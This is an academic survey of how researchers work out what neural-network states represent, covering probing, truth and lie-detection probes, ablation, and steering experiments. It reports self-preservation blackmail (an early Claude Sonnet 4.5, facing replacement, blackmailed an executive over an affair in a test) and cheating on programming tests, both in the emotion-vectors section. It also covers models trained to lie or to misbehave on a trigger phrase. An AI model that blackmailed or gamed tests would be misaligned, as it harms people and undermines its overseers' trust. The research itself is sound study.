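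The structure of a layer's activations gives useful but limited evidence about what the cat neuron represents. A researcher could compare the layer's activations for foxes that face the camera with those for cats and other foxes. If they fall among the activations for cats, the layer seems not to distinguish the two animals. If they fall among those for other foxes, the layer still distinguishes them, and the neuron may represent something that cats and foxes share. The researcher would then have to check whether later layers use the distinction.

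### The world or what people say about it

The classifier learned about cats only from photographs that people took, selected and labelled. If those people had mistaken foxes facing the camera for cats, training would have rewarded the neuron for responding to those foxes. So perhaps training selected it for detecting what people call "cat".

The problem is more acute for language models that learn only from text. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller illustrated it in 2020 by imagining an octopus that taps a telegraph cable between two castaways. The octopus learns the statistical patterns in their messages, then cuts the cable and answers one castaway in place of the other. It can use the word "coconut" at the right moments without ever having encountered a coconut, so it is unclear what would make its messages about coconuts.

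Coelho Mollo and Millière answer that most people have never been in contact with enriched uranium either, but can still think about it because they learned the word from others, in a chain that leads back to uranium. A language model is one more link in such a chain. They also argue that cameras alone would not solve the problem. They imagine a model that learns to predict the next few seconds of recordings from an implant that captures everything its wearers see, hear and do. That model, too, would have only records of other people's contact with the world.

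*Representational Explanation for Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, a 2026 conference abstract, explains why the uranium example is not enough. The example shows at most that an indirect link can substitute for a direct one. One must also show that training selected the states because they track the world, not because they track how people represent it. If training selected them for the second reason, they would represent only the outlook of the people who wrote the texts. In *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, Cojocariu (2026) agrees that reference to things in the world is what matters here, but considers the problem unsolved.

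Suppose a researcher finds a direction in a model's activations that separates true sentences from false ones. The direction might track truth, or it might track what people tend to write. Common misconceptions can sometimes provide evidence to decide between these readings. For example, many people say that bats are blind, which is false. A direction that tracks truth should group "bats are blind" with the false sentences, while one that tracks what people tend to write may well group it with the true ones. But on subjects where most texts are accurate, both readings fit the same evidence.

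Cappelen and Dever (2021) think that much of this search is misdirected. *Making AI Intelligible* compares it to examining a gold doubloon under a microscope to find out what makes it valuable. The doubloon's value depends on how people treat it, and Cappelen and Dever think an AI system's content likewise depends on its history and its place in a society, as well as on its internal states, a view called externalism. Their main example is an imaginary credit-scoring network that gives an applicant called Lucie a score of 550. Nobody can find "creditworthiness" by tracing 150,000 connections, but the network learned from human credit assessors' decisions, and a bank uses it to decide on loans.

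Cappelen and Dever also reject the idea that networks have enormous disjunctive contents that no human could express, so they would presumably reject "cat or fox facing the camera". Existing externalist theories were built for humans. For example, an externalist can say that someone's visual experience represents a snake rather than a thin striped shape because his ancestors had to avoid snakes. No network has such ancestors, so Cappelen and Dever want to keep the general pattern of these theories and drop the parts specific to humans. To choose among the theories that could result, they recommend the one that gives interpreters the most knowledge, which brings them fairly close to Egan's view that practical aims settle content.

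Externalism is most convincing for outputs such as "550" and "cat", because people already use these symbols in established ways. A neuron in a middle layer has no such public use. Cappelen and Dever see it as an advantage that externalism lets them avoid much of the computational detail, but explaining why a network labeled a particular fox "cat" requires that detail.

Hilary Putnam imagined a planet where a different substance looks and behaves just like water, so people there mean something else by "water". In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) suggests as a compromise that states also have narrow content, which depends only on what is inside the system. An interpreter can usually replace "water" with "the clear liquid around here" and lose little explanatory power. This seems right for predicting outputs, because a network's output depends on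 its weights and input, wherever the network is.

### Errors about the world and errors of prediction

If a language model continues "Bats are" with "blind", the sentence is false, but the model has predicted well if such texts usually continue that way. In the dialogue, Steve makes the same point about models that write that the earth is flat, which are doing a good job by the standard of predicting the next token. People can call these models wrong, but only in the way that they call a Wikipedia article wrong.

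Wu (2026) turns this into a general requirement in *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis*. For the kind of representation Wu is interested in, a mismatch with the world has to count as a failure within the system's own organisation, not merely in an observer's judgment. Wu doubts that existing theories explain how any system first comes to meet this requirement, because they tend to assume at some point that the system already represents things.

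Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that predicting the next token, which they call the model's proximate function, cannot supply the right standard on its own. They look for further functions that involve the world, mainly in the extra training that turns a text predictor into a chatbot. People rank the model's answers by norms that include truthfulness, and the training makes highly ranked kinds of answer more likely. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that this training gives the model the function of producing true statements, so "bats are blind" is now an error by the model's own standard.

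However, people can reward only what they believe to be true. If they think bats are blind, they rank the false answer higher. Goldstein and Levinstein mention the suspicion that such training teaches models to tell people what they want to hear, without directly pushing them towards truth. The argument is stronger when the reward depends on a check that doesn't rely on anyone's opinion, such as whether a computer program runs.

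In a summary of the final version of their paper, published in 2026, Coelho Mollo and Millière add a more tentative argument that prediction alone may sometimes be enough. A model that learns to predict legal moves in a board game does better if some of its states track the board. If Othello-GPT represents a black disc as white, it will often give a high probability to an illegal move. Errors about the board therefore usually lead to prediction errors, so training tends to correct them. The argument works best for games, where the rules tie the moves closely to the board. It is much weaker for bats, because a model can predict very well what people write about bats while being wrong about the animals.

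BERT's error is more like the error about the board. If its later layers rely on the difference between nouns and verbs to judge sentences correctly, then misrepresenting "waltzes" as a verb is a failure by the standard of BERT's own task.

### Properties, propositions and attitudes

"The neuron represents cats" is short for saying that the neuron represents a proposition that can be false, such as that there is a cat in this photograph. A state that represented only the property of being a cat could not be wrong, because a property is neither true nor false. Chalmers distinguishes between representing a property, representing a proposition and taking an attitude to that proposition, such as treating it as true or having it as a goal.

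The differences hardly matter for a classifier, which handles one photograph at a time and does only one thing with it, but they matter a great deal in language. A model that reads "Greg lives in Italy and Anna lives in France" might have the same four features active when the countries are swapped. A list of those features could not explain why it answers "Where does Greg live?" differently after each sentence, so the researcher also has to find out how the model connects each name with a country. In Chalmers's own example, a model with active features for "kill" and "humans" might be representing "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans".

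The explanation of BERT's error also needs a proposition. "Danced" is a verb, so something in BERT should represent the property of being a verb whenever BERT processes the sentence correctly. The researcher claims that BERT attached this property to "waltzes".

Attitudes matter because the same proposition can affect behaviour in different ways. A thermostat, Chalmers suggests, has one state for the actual temperature, say 60 degrees, and another for the target temperature, say 70. Someone who mixed them up would expect it to cool the room. Similarly, a user might write, "Imagine that the Golden Gate Bridge is in Los Angeles. Which city should I visit to see it?" A researcher who finds that the model represents the bridge as in Los Angeles might conclude that the model is mistaken about the bridge's location, and would predict the same answer without the instruction to imagine. If the model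 is only supposing that the bridge is there, that prediction will fail. Like Harding, Chalmers does not need AI systems to have beliefs for this, and he is willing to speak of "models" and "goals" instead.

Some features may not represent anything in this sense. Templeton and colleagues found one in Claude 3 Sonnet that is active when the model is being sycophantic. Chalmers points out that a person can flatter someone without thinking about flattery, so the feature may likewise mark what the model is doing rather than what it represents.

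### How much remains open

Chalmers expects use alone to leave many contents indeterminate, and information to work better for perception than for abstract concepts such as democracy. Combining use and information with a history of training rules out some candidates, but does not always leave only one. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that some of a network's contents may not match any human concept, because networks learn under such different pressures from ours. Cappelen and Dever consider it a mistake to infer strange contents from obscure computations. But even if they are right about what "cat" means as an output, a middle-layer neuron could track a mixture of shapes that no one has a word for.

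Predictions do get worse when a researcher replaces such a content with the nearest familiar word. If she writes down only "cat", she will wrongly expect the neuron to be silent at the next fox that faces the camera. She can avoid this error by writing either "cat, but wrong about foxes facing the camera" or "cat or fox facing the camera". Only the first description treats the neuron's response to such a fox as a mistake, but both imply that the neuron will be active in the same cases. As long as the weights don't change, someone who also knows what the later layers do can predict the classifier's outputs equally well from either description.

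Further training can help distinguish the two interpretations. Suppose the researcher trains the classifier on several thousand more foxes, all correctly labeled. If the neuron represents cats and its responses to foxes are errors, those responses should fade. If it represents cats-or-foxes and works with the tail neuron, the responses should stay, and the classifier should improve by finding a better way to tell foxes from cats. The test isn't perfect, because training might leave a faulty neuron unchanged and adjust later layers to compensate.

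## Evidence from decoding: what internal states carry

To explain the "waltzes" error, a researcher must first check whether anything in BERT differs between nouns and verbs. The usual method is decoding, which means training a probe and testing it on new sentences.

Harding gives three criteria for a state to represent a property: the state carries information about the property, the model uses that information, and the state can misrepresent the property. Decoding tests only the first. Testing the other two requires changing the activations. Philosophers of cognitive science widely endorse conditions like these, and Harding regards them as building blocks for a theory rather than as necessary and sufficient conditions.

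### From a probe's loss to bits

According to Harding, the information criterion holds if one can find a successful probe, meaning one whose average loss on held-out inputs is below some threshold. A probe assigns a probability to each possible answer, and its loss on one word is −log₂ of the probability it assigned to the correct answer. The loss is 0 bits if that probability was 100%, 1 bit if it was 50%, and 3.3 bits if it was 10%.

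The average loss L puts a floor under the mutual information between the property Z and the activation h, as Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, show. Mutual information is the measure that Yetman uses, and it comes out the same whichever of the two quantities goes first:

I(Z;h) = H(Z) − H(Z|h)

The remaining uncertainty, H(Z|h), is that of someone who draws the best possible conclusions from the activation. A real probe usually draws worse conclusions, so its expected loss is larger by some amount K, which is never negative:

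L = H(Z|h) + K

Putting L in place of H(Z|h) can therefore only make the result smaller:

I(Z;h) ≥ H(Z) − L

Suppose that half the words in a test are nouns and half are verbs. Then H(Z) is 1 bit, and a probe with a loss of 0.2 bits shows that the activations carry at least 0.8 bits about the difference. (Software often reports losses in natural logarithms, and a reported loss of 0.2 would then be 0.29 bits.)

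A probe with high loss doesn't establish whether the activations carry the information. If its loss on a one-bit label is 1 bit, the lower bound on the information is zero, but the activations may still carry the full bit in a form that this probe can't decode. Even an accurate probe can have high loss. One that is right 95% of the time, but assigns the correct answer a one-in-a-million probability whenever it is wrong, has a loss of about 1 bit.

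### The sentence already contains the answer

Even a high floor on the information in BERT's activations is weak evidence about their content. BERT computes the activations from the sentence, and processing cannot add information (the data-processing inequality), so they carry at most as much information about parts of speech as the sentence does. Pimentel and colleagues add that if no two sentences produce exactly the same activations, which is almost certain, one could in principle recover the sentence from the activations, so they carry exactly as much. Since a linguist can tell from the sentence that "waltzes" is a noun, we knew the activations carried that information before anyone trained a probe.

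Pimentel and colleagues accept that a powerful enough probe could do the whole linguistic task itself. They argue that, in terms of information, a probe learning the task is no different from the activations encoding the answer, so researchers should always use the best probe they can train. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, conclude instead that mutual information is the wrong thing to measure. An encrypted document carries as much information about its topic as the readable version, but someone without the key can't use it. This conclusion seems better for explaining outputs, because BERT's later layers are also limited in what they can extract from the earlier ones.

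Pimentel and colleagues' results show that activations can carry many bits about a property while adding little to what the word itself reveals. In their English text, the uncertainty about a word's part of speech was 3.61 bits. Their probe on a multilingual version of BERT had a loss of 0.23 bits, so the activations carry at least 3.38 bits of information about it. But a probe on fastText, which gives each word the same list of numbers in every sentence, had a loss of only 0.39 bits, so nearly all the information comes from knowing which word it is. BERT gave a higher estimate than fastText in only five of the eleven languages they tested. In some others, such as Turkish, BERT's estimate was lower. The true quantity cannot be lower for BERT, so the difference must come from imperfect probes.

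### Control tasks and conditional probing

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposes a way to check how much of a probe's accuracy comes from what the probe itself learns. The real task was to predict each word's part of speech from the internal states of ELMo, a 2018 language model, using English text that linguists had labelled with 45 parts of speech. For the control task, Hewitt and Liang gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag and kept it for every occurrence, so "cat" might always count as an adverb. Because the tags are random, knowing English doesn't help, and a probe can only recognise each word and memorise its tag. The paper defines selectivity as a probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

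| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes look equally good only if we ignore how well the second can memorise meaningless labels. On a harder task, finding the word that each word grammatically depends on, a probe with 1,000 hidden units did slightly better on the control (93.0%) than on the real task (92.3%).

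Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their order. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% vs. 96.6%) but less selective (26.0 vs. 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suspect that words are easier to identify from the first layer, and that this helps a probe with both tasks.

A probe's score on a control task may depend partly on the activations and not just on the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) raises the same problem, after a probing method that had looked highly selective by other tests scored 74.48% on a control task. Pimentel and colleagues object to penalising memorisation at all, since people also have to memorise words to learn a language. But researchers still compare probes with versions trained on shuffled labels, and they now design the shuffling to control for the shortcut they are worried about. *Chain-of-Thought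 Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether patching in a given state from a model's step-by-step reasoning will succeed. Success depends on how far along the reasoning the state comes from, so the paper shuffles labels only among states at the same position. All 50 of its probes did better than these controls.

Conditional probing deals with the word-identity problem more directly. Hewitt and colleagues train one probe on a baseline B, such as the fixed list of numbers for each word, and another on B together with the activation h. What counts is the difference:

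performance(B and h) − performance(B alone)

Comparing a probe on h with a probe on B can mislead. Suppose a layer kept only the part-of-speech information that the word itself doesn't settle, such as whether "love" is a noun or a verb in a given sentence. A probe on that layer would do worse than one on the words alone, because most words are unambiguous. Conditional probing would count all the information the layer adds to the words. By the simple comparison, ELMo's first layer offered 0.20 bits more than the words did and its second 0.16, but by conditional probing the figures were 0.22 and 0.20. In RoBERTa, a model similar to BERT, the simple comparison suggested that part-of-speech information fades in the later layers, but Hewitt and colleagues found that only the part already available from the words fades.

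These decoding experiments measure usable information, the information that a chosen family of probes (here, linear probes) can extract. Unlike mutual information, usable information can increase as a network processes its input, just as decrypting a document makes its topic easier to find.

Comparisons with baselines are especially informative for facts that no single word reveals. Li, Nye and Andreas (2021), in *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, gave two language models, BART and T5, texts that describe the contents of several beakers and then give instructions to pour, drain or mix them. They trained a linear probe to decode each beaker's final contents. The probe was completely correct for about 75% of the beakers. Assuming that nothing had changed was correct for about 63%, as was a probe on models without the usual training on large amounts of text. The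 models therefore seem to keep some track of the beakers' contents, although the probe got every beaker in a text right at most 14% of the time.

Researchers must still choose the right baseline. Conditioning on word identity shows that an activation adds information related to nouns and verbs, but that information could be about whether the word follows a verb rather than whether it is one. Choosing a probe family also involves a guess. Harding treats probes as stand-ins for how later layers might read the activations. On her reading, control tasks rule out probes that memorise because the later layers presumably don't memorise. But if those layers combine numbers in ways that a linear probe can't, a linear probe is a poor stand-in, even if it is highly selective.

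### The search for what models hold true

The best-known use of probes on language models is to test whether the models represent which statements are true. If they do, a probe could explain a false output by showing whether the model represented the statement as true or produced it despite representing it as false.

Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, argue that a model needs some internal representation of whether a statement is true to predict text well. The text after "The sun orbits the Earth" is likely to be about this being a misconception, while the text after "The Earth orbits the sun" is more likely to be about other planets. They collected 6,084 true and false statements on six topics, such as cities, animals and chemical elements. They made most of the false ones by swapping entries in a table, for example "The atomic number of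 Hydrogen is 34". They then trained a small network to classify statements as true or false from a model's activations on five topics, and tested it on the sixth. With Facebook's OPT-6.7b, accuracy at the best layer averaged 71%, ranging from 61% on animals to 81% on cities. With LLaMA 2, the average reached 83%. Showing OPT a few labelled examples and asking it about the next statement gave only about 54%.

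In 2022, Burns and colleagues tried to find a direction for truth in a model's internal states without using labels. Their method, Contrast-Consistent Search, presents each statement in a "true" and a "false" version and looks for a direction that gives the two versions confident probabilities adding up to 1. A direction that tracks truth meets these conditions, but so would one that tracks what most people believe or what a particular author would say. According to Azaria and Mitchell, the method improved on simply asking the model by about 4%.

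Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, tested both methods and report that they fail to generalise in very basic ways. They rebuilt Azaria and Mitchell's probes for LLaMA 30b. On scientific facts, a topic missing from their training, the probes scored between 81% and 83%. When the statements were negated, turning "The earth orbits the sun" into "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", the same probes scored between 37% and 41%, well below guessing. A probe that ignored "doesn't" would have scored about 18%, so the probes' scores fell between those expected from ignoring negation and from guessing.

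Levinstein and Herrmann then expanded the probes' training data to include all the original topics, including the scientific facts, and 550 labelled negations about companies. Accuracy on the negated facts rose only to between 53% and 60%. They conclude that the probes had probably learned to detect something that correlates with truth in the training sentences but not elsewhere. Labelling it "truth" would be the same kind of mistake as labelling a state "verb" when it responds to the ending "-es".

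Training such probes on true labels creates a further difficulty. If a model has learned the misconception that bats are blind, a probe that read the model correctly would classify "bats are blind" as true, and training would count this as an error. Training therefore pushes the probe towards the facts even where the model differs from them, and someone explaining a false output would want to know about those differences.

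In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) used patching to look for truth-related states. They gave LLaMA-2-13B a few labelled examples followed by "The city of Chicago is in Canada. This statement is:", and copied in single activations from a run on the same text with "Toronto" in place of "Chicago". Some of the activations that affected the answer seemed to represent the city, and others already encoded the word "true". A group in between came at the end of the statement, and Marks and Tegmark suggested that this group represents whether the statement is true. Williams and colleagues note that Marks and Tegmark also built new datasets to address the failures that Levinstein and Herrmann had found. The patching is better evidence than a probe alone, though swapping the cities also changes whether the city and country commonly occur together.

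In 2025, Herrmann and Levinstein set out four criteria for treating an internal state as a belief:

- Accuracy: the state mostly agrees with the facts on subjects the model could have learned about.
- Coherence: it treats a statement and its negation as opposites, and respects other logical relations.
- Uniformity: it works in the same way across subjects.
- Use: the model's behaviour depends on it.

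A state can meet these criteria to different degrees. Azaria and Mitchell's probes did fairly well on accuracy, but the negation test suggests they did badly on coherence.

### Truth and deception probes in 2025 and 2026

Results on whether truth is represented uniformly across subjects differ between models. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) compares the distance between true and false statements in each layer with the spread within each group. In Llama-3.1-8B, it identifies layer 12 as the best place to look for truth. In the older Llama-2-7B, true and false statements separated clearly only when they were about Spanish–English translation, so any representation of truth it has may be specific to certain subjects. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) compares original statements with altered versions and concludes that representations of truthfulness rely on superficial resemblance.

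Detecting lies is harder than detecting falsehoods, because a model may say something false by mistake. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) counts a reply as a lie if the model was told to deceive and gave a wrong answer about something it otherwise gets right. This definition does not depend on whether the model has beliefs. But a probe trained on such replies could detect the instruction to deceive instead of the lie, which is one reason the paper also tests its probes on other kinds of lie.

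A similar confusion arises in role-play. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) collected 8,916 responses from three models playing characters who reject well-known facts, such as a conspiracy theorist. They tested eight probes from earlier work and found that many failed to flag the falsehoods, particularly when the correct and incorrect answers came from the same character. Success across different characters is weaker evidence that a probe detects falsehood, since it could be detecting which character the model is playing.

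Testing lie detectors properly requires models that say one thing while verifiably believing another. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) trained 13 such models and checked their beliefs in the reasoning they write before answering. The paper also tested four detectors on 31 ordinary models, with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters, that were prompted to lie. There, the detectors worked better on more capable models. On the specially trained models, both activation probes did much worse. Only a judge that reads the written reasoning stayed strong, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82, which Cooney attributes partly to having chosen models whose beliefs appear in that reasoning. The paper concludes that current lie detectors can't support high-confidence claims about what models believe.

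An alternative to decoding a model's internal states is to ask the model directly. Anthropic reported in 2025 that asking a model to classify its own statements as truthful or not gave an average AUROC of 0.82. (AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen lie gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen honest statement, so guessing gives 0.5.) The best technique tried, which used a version of the model trained to be honest, reached 0.88. These figures and Cooney's come from different tests and are not directly comparable, but a probe is worth its extra complexity only if it does better than asking the model.

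Two other problems would remain even with a perfect truth probe. First, *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception* (Berger, 2026) shows that some models can reliably mislead people without saying anything false, so a truth probe would have no falsehood to detect. Second, for some models it is unclear whether a deception probe should go off. Smith and Chughtai (2025) discuss models that researchers had trained to misbehave whenever a certain phrase appears. Such a model might be deceiving people strategically, or it might only have a conditioned reflex.

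### What a probe would show about "waltzes"

Suppose a probe that identifies the part of speech of 97% of words correctly gives "verb" a probability of 95% for "waltzes" where the word is used as a noun. Harding measures how much information a single activation carries, relative to a probe, by how confident the probe's prediction is, whether or not it is correct. By that measure, the activation carries a lot of information about the word's part of speech. But the error could arise because BERT's activation is the kind it produces for verbs, or because the probe misclassified an unusual word. In Hewitt and Liang's experiments, a probe with 1,000 hidden units often labelled words ending in "-s" as plural names. Hewitt and Liang treated this as a possible sign that the probe's predictions did not accurately reflect what ELMo had learned. Pimentel and colleagues replied that the solution is to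 use a better probe.

The researcher can reduce this doubt by training several kinds of probe and checking whether they agree about "waltzes". She can also apply them to thousands of other sentences. Suppose BERT wrongly rejects 30% of the grammatical sentences in which the probes mistake a noun for a verb, but only 5% of other grammatical sentences. The probes would then help her predict BERT's errors, and her explanation would seem much more likely than it did from one sentence. If none of the probes could distinguish nouns from verbs in any layer after she controlled for word identity, her explanation would be hard to believe.

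Even the favourable result would not show that misidentifying nouns causes BERT's wrong answers. When words are rare, BERT might misidentify parts of speech and, separately, which verbs can take an object, and only the second mistake might affect its answers. The probes would then predict the wrong answers just as well.

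## Evidence from intervention: what the network uses

To find out whether BERT's later layers use the information about nouns and verbs in an internal state, a researcher has to change the state and run the rest of the network again. She can easily overwrite any number in the state, but it is much harder to know what information she has changed, because the same numbers carry information about many properties at once.

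### Ablation, control and correction

Harding defines interventions by what they do to the probes that she treats as stand-ins for BERT's later layers. Each of her conditions on an edit to an activation h has to hold for every successful probe g that is a plausible stand-in. (If everything after h were linear, for example, only linear probes would count.)

Write a(h) for the activation after the edit. The ablation condition is that the edit makes every such probe for the property less certain:

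H(g(a(h))) > H(g(h))

Here H is the entropy of the probabilities that the probe gives. The control condition is that probes for every other property Y give nearly the same probabilities as before:

D(gᵧ(h) ‖ gᵧ(a(h))) ≈ 0

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they become more different. An edit that meets both conditions is an ablation. Harding says that if an ablation makes the output for an input worse, the system used the information when processing that input.

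A correction also has to meet the control condition, but it moves the probes' predictions closer to the truth instead of making the probes less certain. If the output then improves, Harding says the activation misrepresented the property.

The control condition protects against edits that also disrupt information about which words belong together. In one of Harding's examples, BERT fills the gap in "The man with the children … at us" and correctly ranks "waves" above "wave". If it stops doing so after a researcher removes the information about which nouns are singular, the edit may also have damaged the information about which noun goes with the verb.

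If the probes give "waltzes" a 95% probability of being a verb, the entropy is 0.29 bits. An edit that lowers the probability to 60% raises the entropy to 0.97 bits, so it meets the ablation condition. To check the control condition, the researcher also needs probes for other properties, such as whether the word is plural and whether it is the object of "danced". If a probe gives "object" a probability of 90% before the edit and 88% after it, the divergence is 0.003 bits, which she can ignore. If the probability instead drops to 50%, the divergence is 0.53 bits, and the edit has also changed how BERT parses the sentence.

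If BERT classifies the sentence as ungrammatical because the activation indicates a verb, then an ablation that makes the activation less definite should raise the probability of "grammatical" and so improve the output. By Harding's definition of use, BERT would then not have used the information on this sentence, even though the information caused the error. It seems better to run the ablation on similar sentences that BERT classifies correctly, where it should make the output worse, or to test only whether the output changes.

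An edit counts as a correction of "waltzes" if it moves the probes towards "noun" by any amount. But an edit that raises the probability of "noun" only from 5% to 20% also raises the entropy, from 0.29 to 0.72 bits, so it is an ablation too. To find out whether BERT needed the right answer or only less confidence in the wrong one, the researcher should push the probes most of the way to "noun".

In practice, nobody can train every plausible probe or control for every property. Harding suggests training several probes for each property, keeping the edit small, and comparing its side effects with those of random edits of the same size. She also proposes building the edit in small steps that move the part-of-speech probe's output towards the correct answer, with a penalty for disturbing the other probes. Some properties may still be impossible to separate. Being a noun and being the object of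 "danced" go together so closely that perhaps no edit can change one without the other. In such cases, Harding is willing to say it is indeterminate which of the two the activation represents.

### Erasing a property with linear probes

Iterative null space projection, which Ravfogel and colleagues introduced in 2020, is a popular approximation to ablation. A researcher trains a linear probe for part of speech, then removes from every activation the component along the directions the probe uses. She trains a new probe on what remains and repeats the process until no linear probe can predict part of speech.

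Harding has two main objections. One is that the method removes only what linear probes can read. Ravfogel and colleagues themselves showed that a non-linear probe could still recover the erased property, and BERT's later layers are not linear either. The other is that the method can alter other properties too. For example, if activations had just two numbers, the part-of-speech probe might read the first number and a probe for plurals might read 0.6 times the first plus 0.8 times the second. On the activation (3, 1), the plural probe would read 2.6. The projection would turn the activation into (0, 1), and the reading would fall to 0.8. The reading would stay the same only if the two directions were at right angles, and a layer that represents more properties than it has dimensions can't keep them all at right angles.

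The method is also stronger than it has to be. It reduces the linear probe to guessing, whereas Harding's ablation condition requires only some increase in uncertainty. She still thinks the method gives useful coarse evidence. If BERT accepted the "waltzes" sentence after the projection, the verb explanation would gain some support, but a researcher would want to know what else the projection had damaged.

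### From Dallas to Sacramento

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) describes a well-known intervention on a commercial language model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. Given the text "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model continues with "Austin". It might first identify the state as Texas, or it might use a memorised link between Dallas and Austin. The paper presents evidence that it does both.

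Lindsey and colleagues found the intermediate step in a substitute model. They trained a cross-layer transcoder to reproduce the outputs of Haiku's MLPs using 30 million features, few of which are active at once. The substitute uses Haiku's attention patterns and, on each prompt, adds correction terms for whatever the features fail to reproduce. The researchers then traced which features increased the activity of which others. Features they had labelled "Dallas" activated "Texas" features, which, together with features for saying a capital, led to "Austin".

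Next they intervened on Haiku itself. Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" features but hardly affected the features for saying a capital, and Haiku named the capitals of other states. Suppressing the features for saying a capital made Haiku continue with something other than a capital. Finally, they ran the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" to find "California" features. When they activated these in the original prompt and suppressed the "Texas" features, Haiku answered "Sacramento".

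The swap is much better evidence than the suppression. Yetman says altering a representation should change behaviour in ways that fit its supposed content. Many kinds of damage could stop a model from saying "Austin", but very few would make it name the capital of California. Lindsey and colleagues also chose their labels before they saw the results of the interventions, so they couldn't adjust the labels to fit the results.

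Haiku itself produced the answer "Sacramento", but the features that the researchers manipulated belong to the substitute, a transcoder. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) point out that researchers judge a transcoder by whether its outputs match the original's. Two different mechanisms with the same outputs would pass this test equally well, so the readable parts of the transcoder may not correspond to any part of Haiku. A substitute that badly misdescribed Haiku would tend to make wrong predictions about interventions, and Šekrst and Geld conclude that the experiment reduces the problem without removing it.

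When Lindsey and colleagues intervene, they hold activations at their edited values up to a chosen layer. This guarantees that features before that layer change as their diagram predicts, so those changes don't independently confirm the diagram. They therefore rely mainly on changes in the model's output. They also report that their diagrams gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the published cases are successes.

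### Steering with emotion vectors

If an internal state represents Texas, we can predict precisely which capital the network should name, because Texas has only one. It is harder to predict what should follow from a state that represents desperation. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) studied states that represent emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5. To get a vector for each emotion, they had the model write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotion words, averaged the activations over the stories for one emotion, and subtracted the average over all emotions. They also removed the main directions along which activations vary in emotionally neutral text.

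The vectors respond to more than emotional words. When a user says he feels great after taking Tylenol and asks for more, the "terrified" vector is more active if the dose was 8,000 mg than if it was 1,000 mg.

To test whether the vectors affect preferences, Sofroniew and colleagues asked the model to choose between pairs of activities and used its choices to give each activity an Elo score, the rating system used in chess. Adding the "blissful" vector while the model read about an activity raised the activity's score by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered it by 303. Across 35 emotions, the effect of adding a vector closely followed the correlation between its natural activation and the scores (r = 0.85). However, the added vectors were half as long as a typical activation, and Harding warns that a large edit can push an activation outside its usual range, which can itself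 cause strange behaviour.

The effects on misconduct came from much smaller additions. In one test, the model plays an email assistant that learns it is about to be replaced, and that the executive in charge is having an affair. An early version of Sonnet 4.5 blackmailed him in 22% of runs. (The final version recognised the test too often to be useful here.) Adding the "desperate" vector at 5% of an activation's typical length raised the rate to 72%, and subtracting "calm" raised it to 66%. Subtracting "desperate" or adding "calm" lowered it to 0%. On programming tasks that the model could pass only by cheating, it cheated about 5% of the time with "desperate" strongly subtracted and about 70% of the time with it strongly added.

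These results rule out some rival explanations. General disruption would not lower the rate in one direction and raise it in the other. Unpleasantness in general doesn't explain the blackmail either, since both "happy" and "sad" reduced it. But interpretations close to "desperate" remain possible. The same vector also makes words such as "urgent" and "bankrupt" more likely, and a state representing time running out could have increased blackmail just as much.

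The choice of outcome also affects what an intervention appears to show. Adding a little of the "angry" vector increased blackmail, while adding a lot reduced it. The transcripts show that, with the larger amount, the model became so enraged that it told the whole company about the affair, which left it with nothing to use as blackmail. The blackmail rates alone could suggest, wrongly, that strong anger restrains the model.

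Sofroniew and colleagues find that the vectors track whichever emotion is relevant at that point in the text, not the lasting state of any one character, and they say that the vectors do not imply subjective experience. It would therefore also be a mistake to infer that Claude blackmailed the executive because it felt desperate, since a network can use a representation of desperation without being in any state that resembles it. Sofroniew and colleagues do speak of "functional emotions", but *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) disputes even this, arguing that the vectors alter outputs without reorganising attention, decision speed and motivation as emotions do in animals.

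### Swapping concepts on the way to an answer

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), Gurnee and colleagues, also at Anthropic, compute one direction for each token in the vocabulary, using a method they call the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. For each token, they calculate how a small change to the activation at a given layer would affect the model's tendency to produce that token, now or later in the text, and average this over 1,000 ordinary prompts. Each direction corresponds to a known token, so researchers don't have to label it afterwards, as they do with directions from a sparse autoencoder.

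To replace one concept with another, researchers measure how much of each concept's direction an activation contains and exchange the two amounts. An activation with 3 units of "spider" and 0.5 of "ant" ends up with 0.5 of "spider" and 3 of "ant". Everything at right angles to both directions stays the same. Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude Sonnet 4.5 answers "8", although the word "spider" isn't in the prompt. After "spider" is swapped with "ant" in its activations, it answers "6".

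On 50 questions with an unspoken middle step of this kind, the swap produced the new answer in 70% of cases for Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 and 54% for Haiku 4.5. The "spider" direction might already have contained some "8", in which case the swap would only have exchanged the answers. To test this, Gurnee and colleagues also swapped the answers directly. Swapping the middle step took effect earlier than swapping the answers, by about 17% of the network's depth, which suggests that the model uses the animal before it has computed the number.

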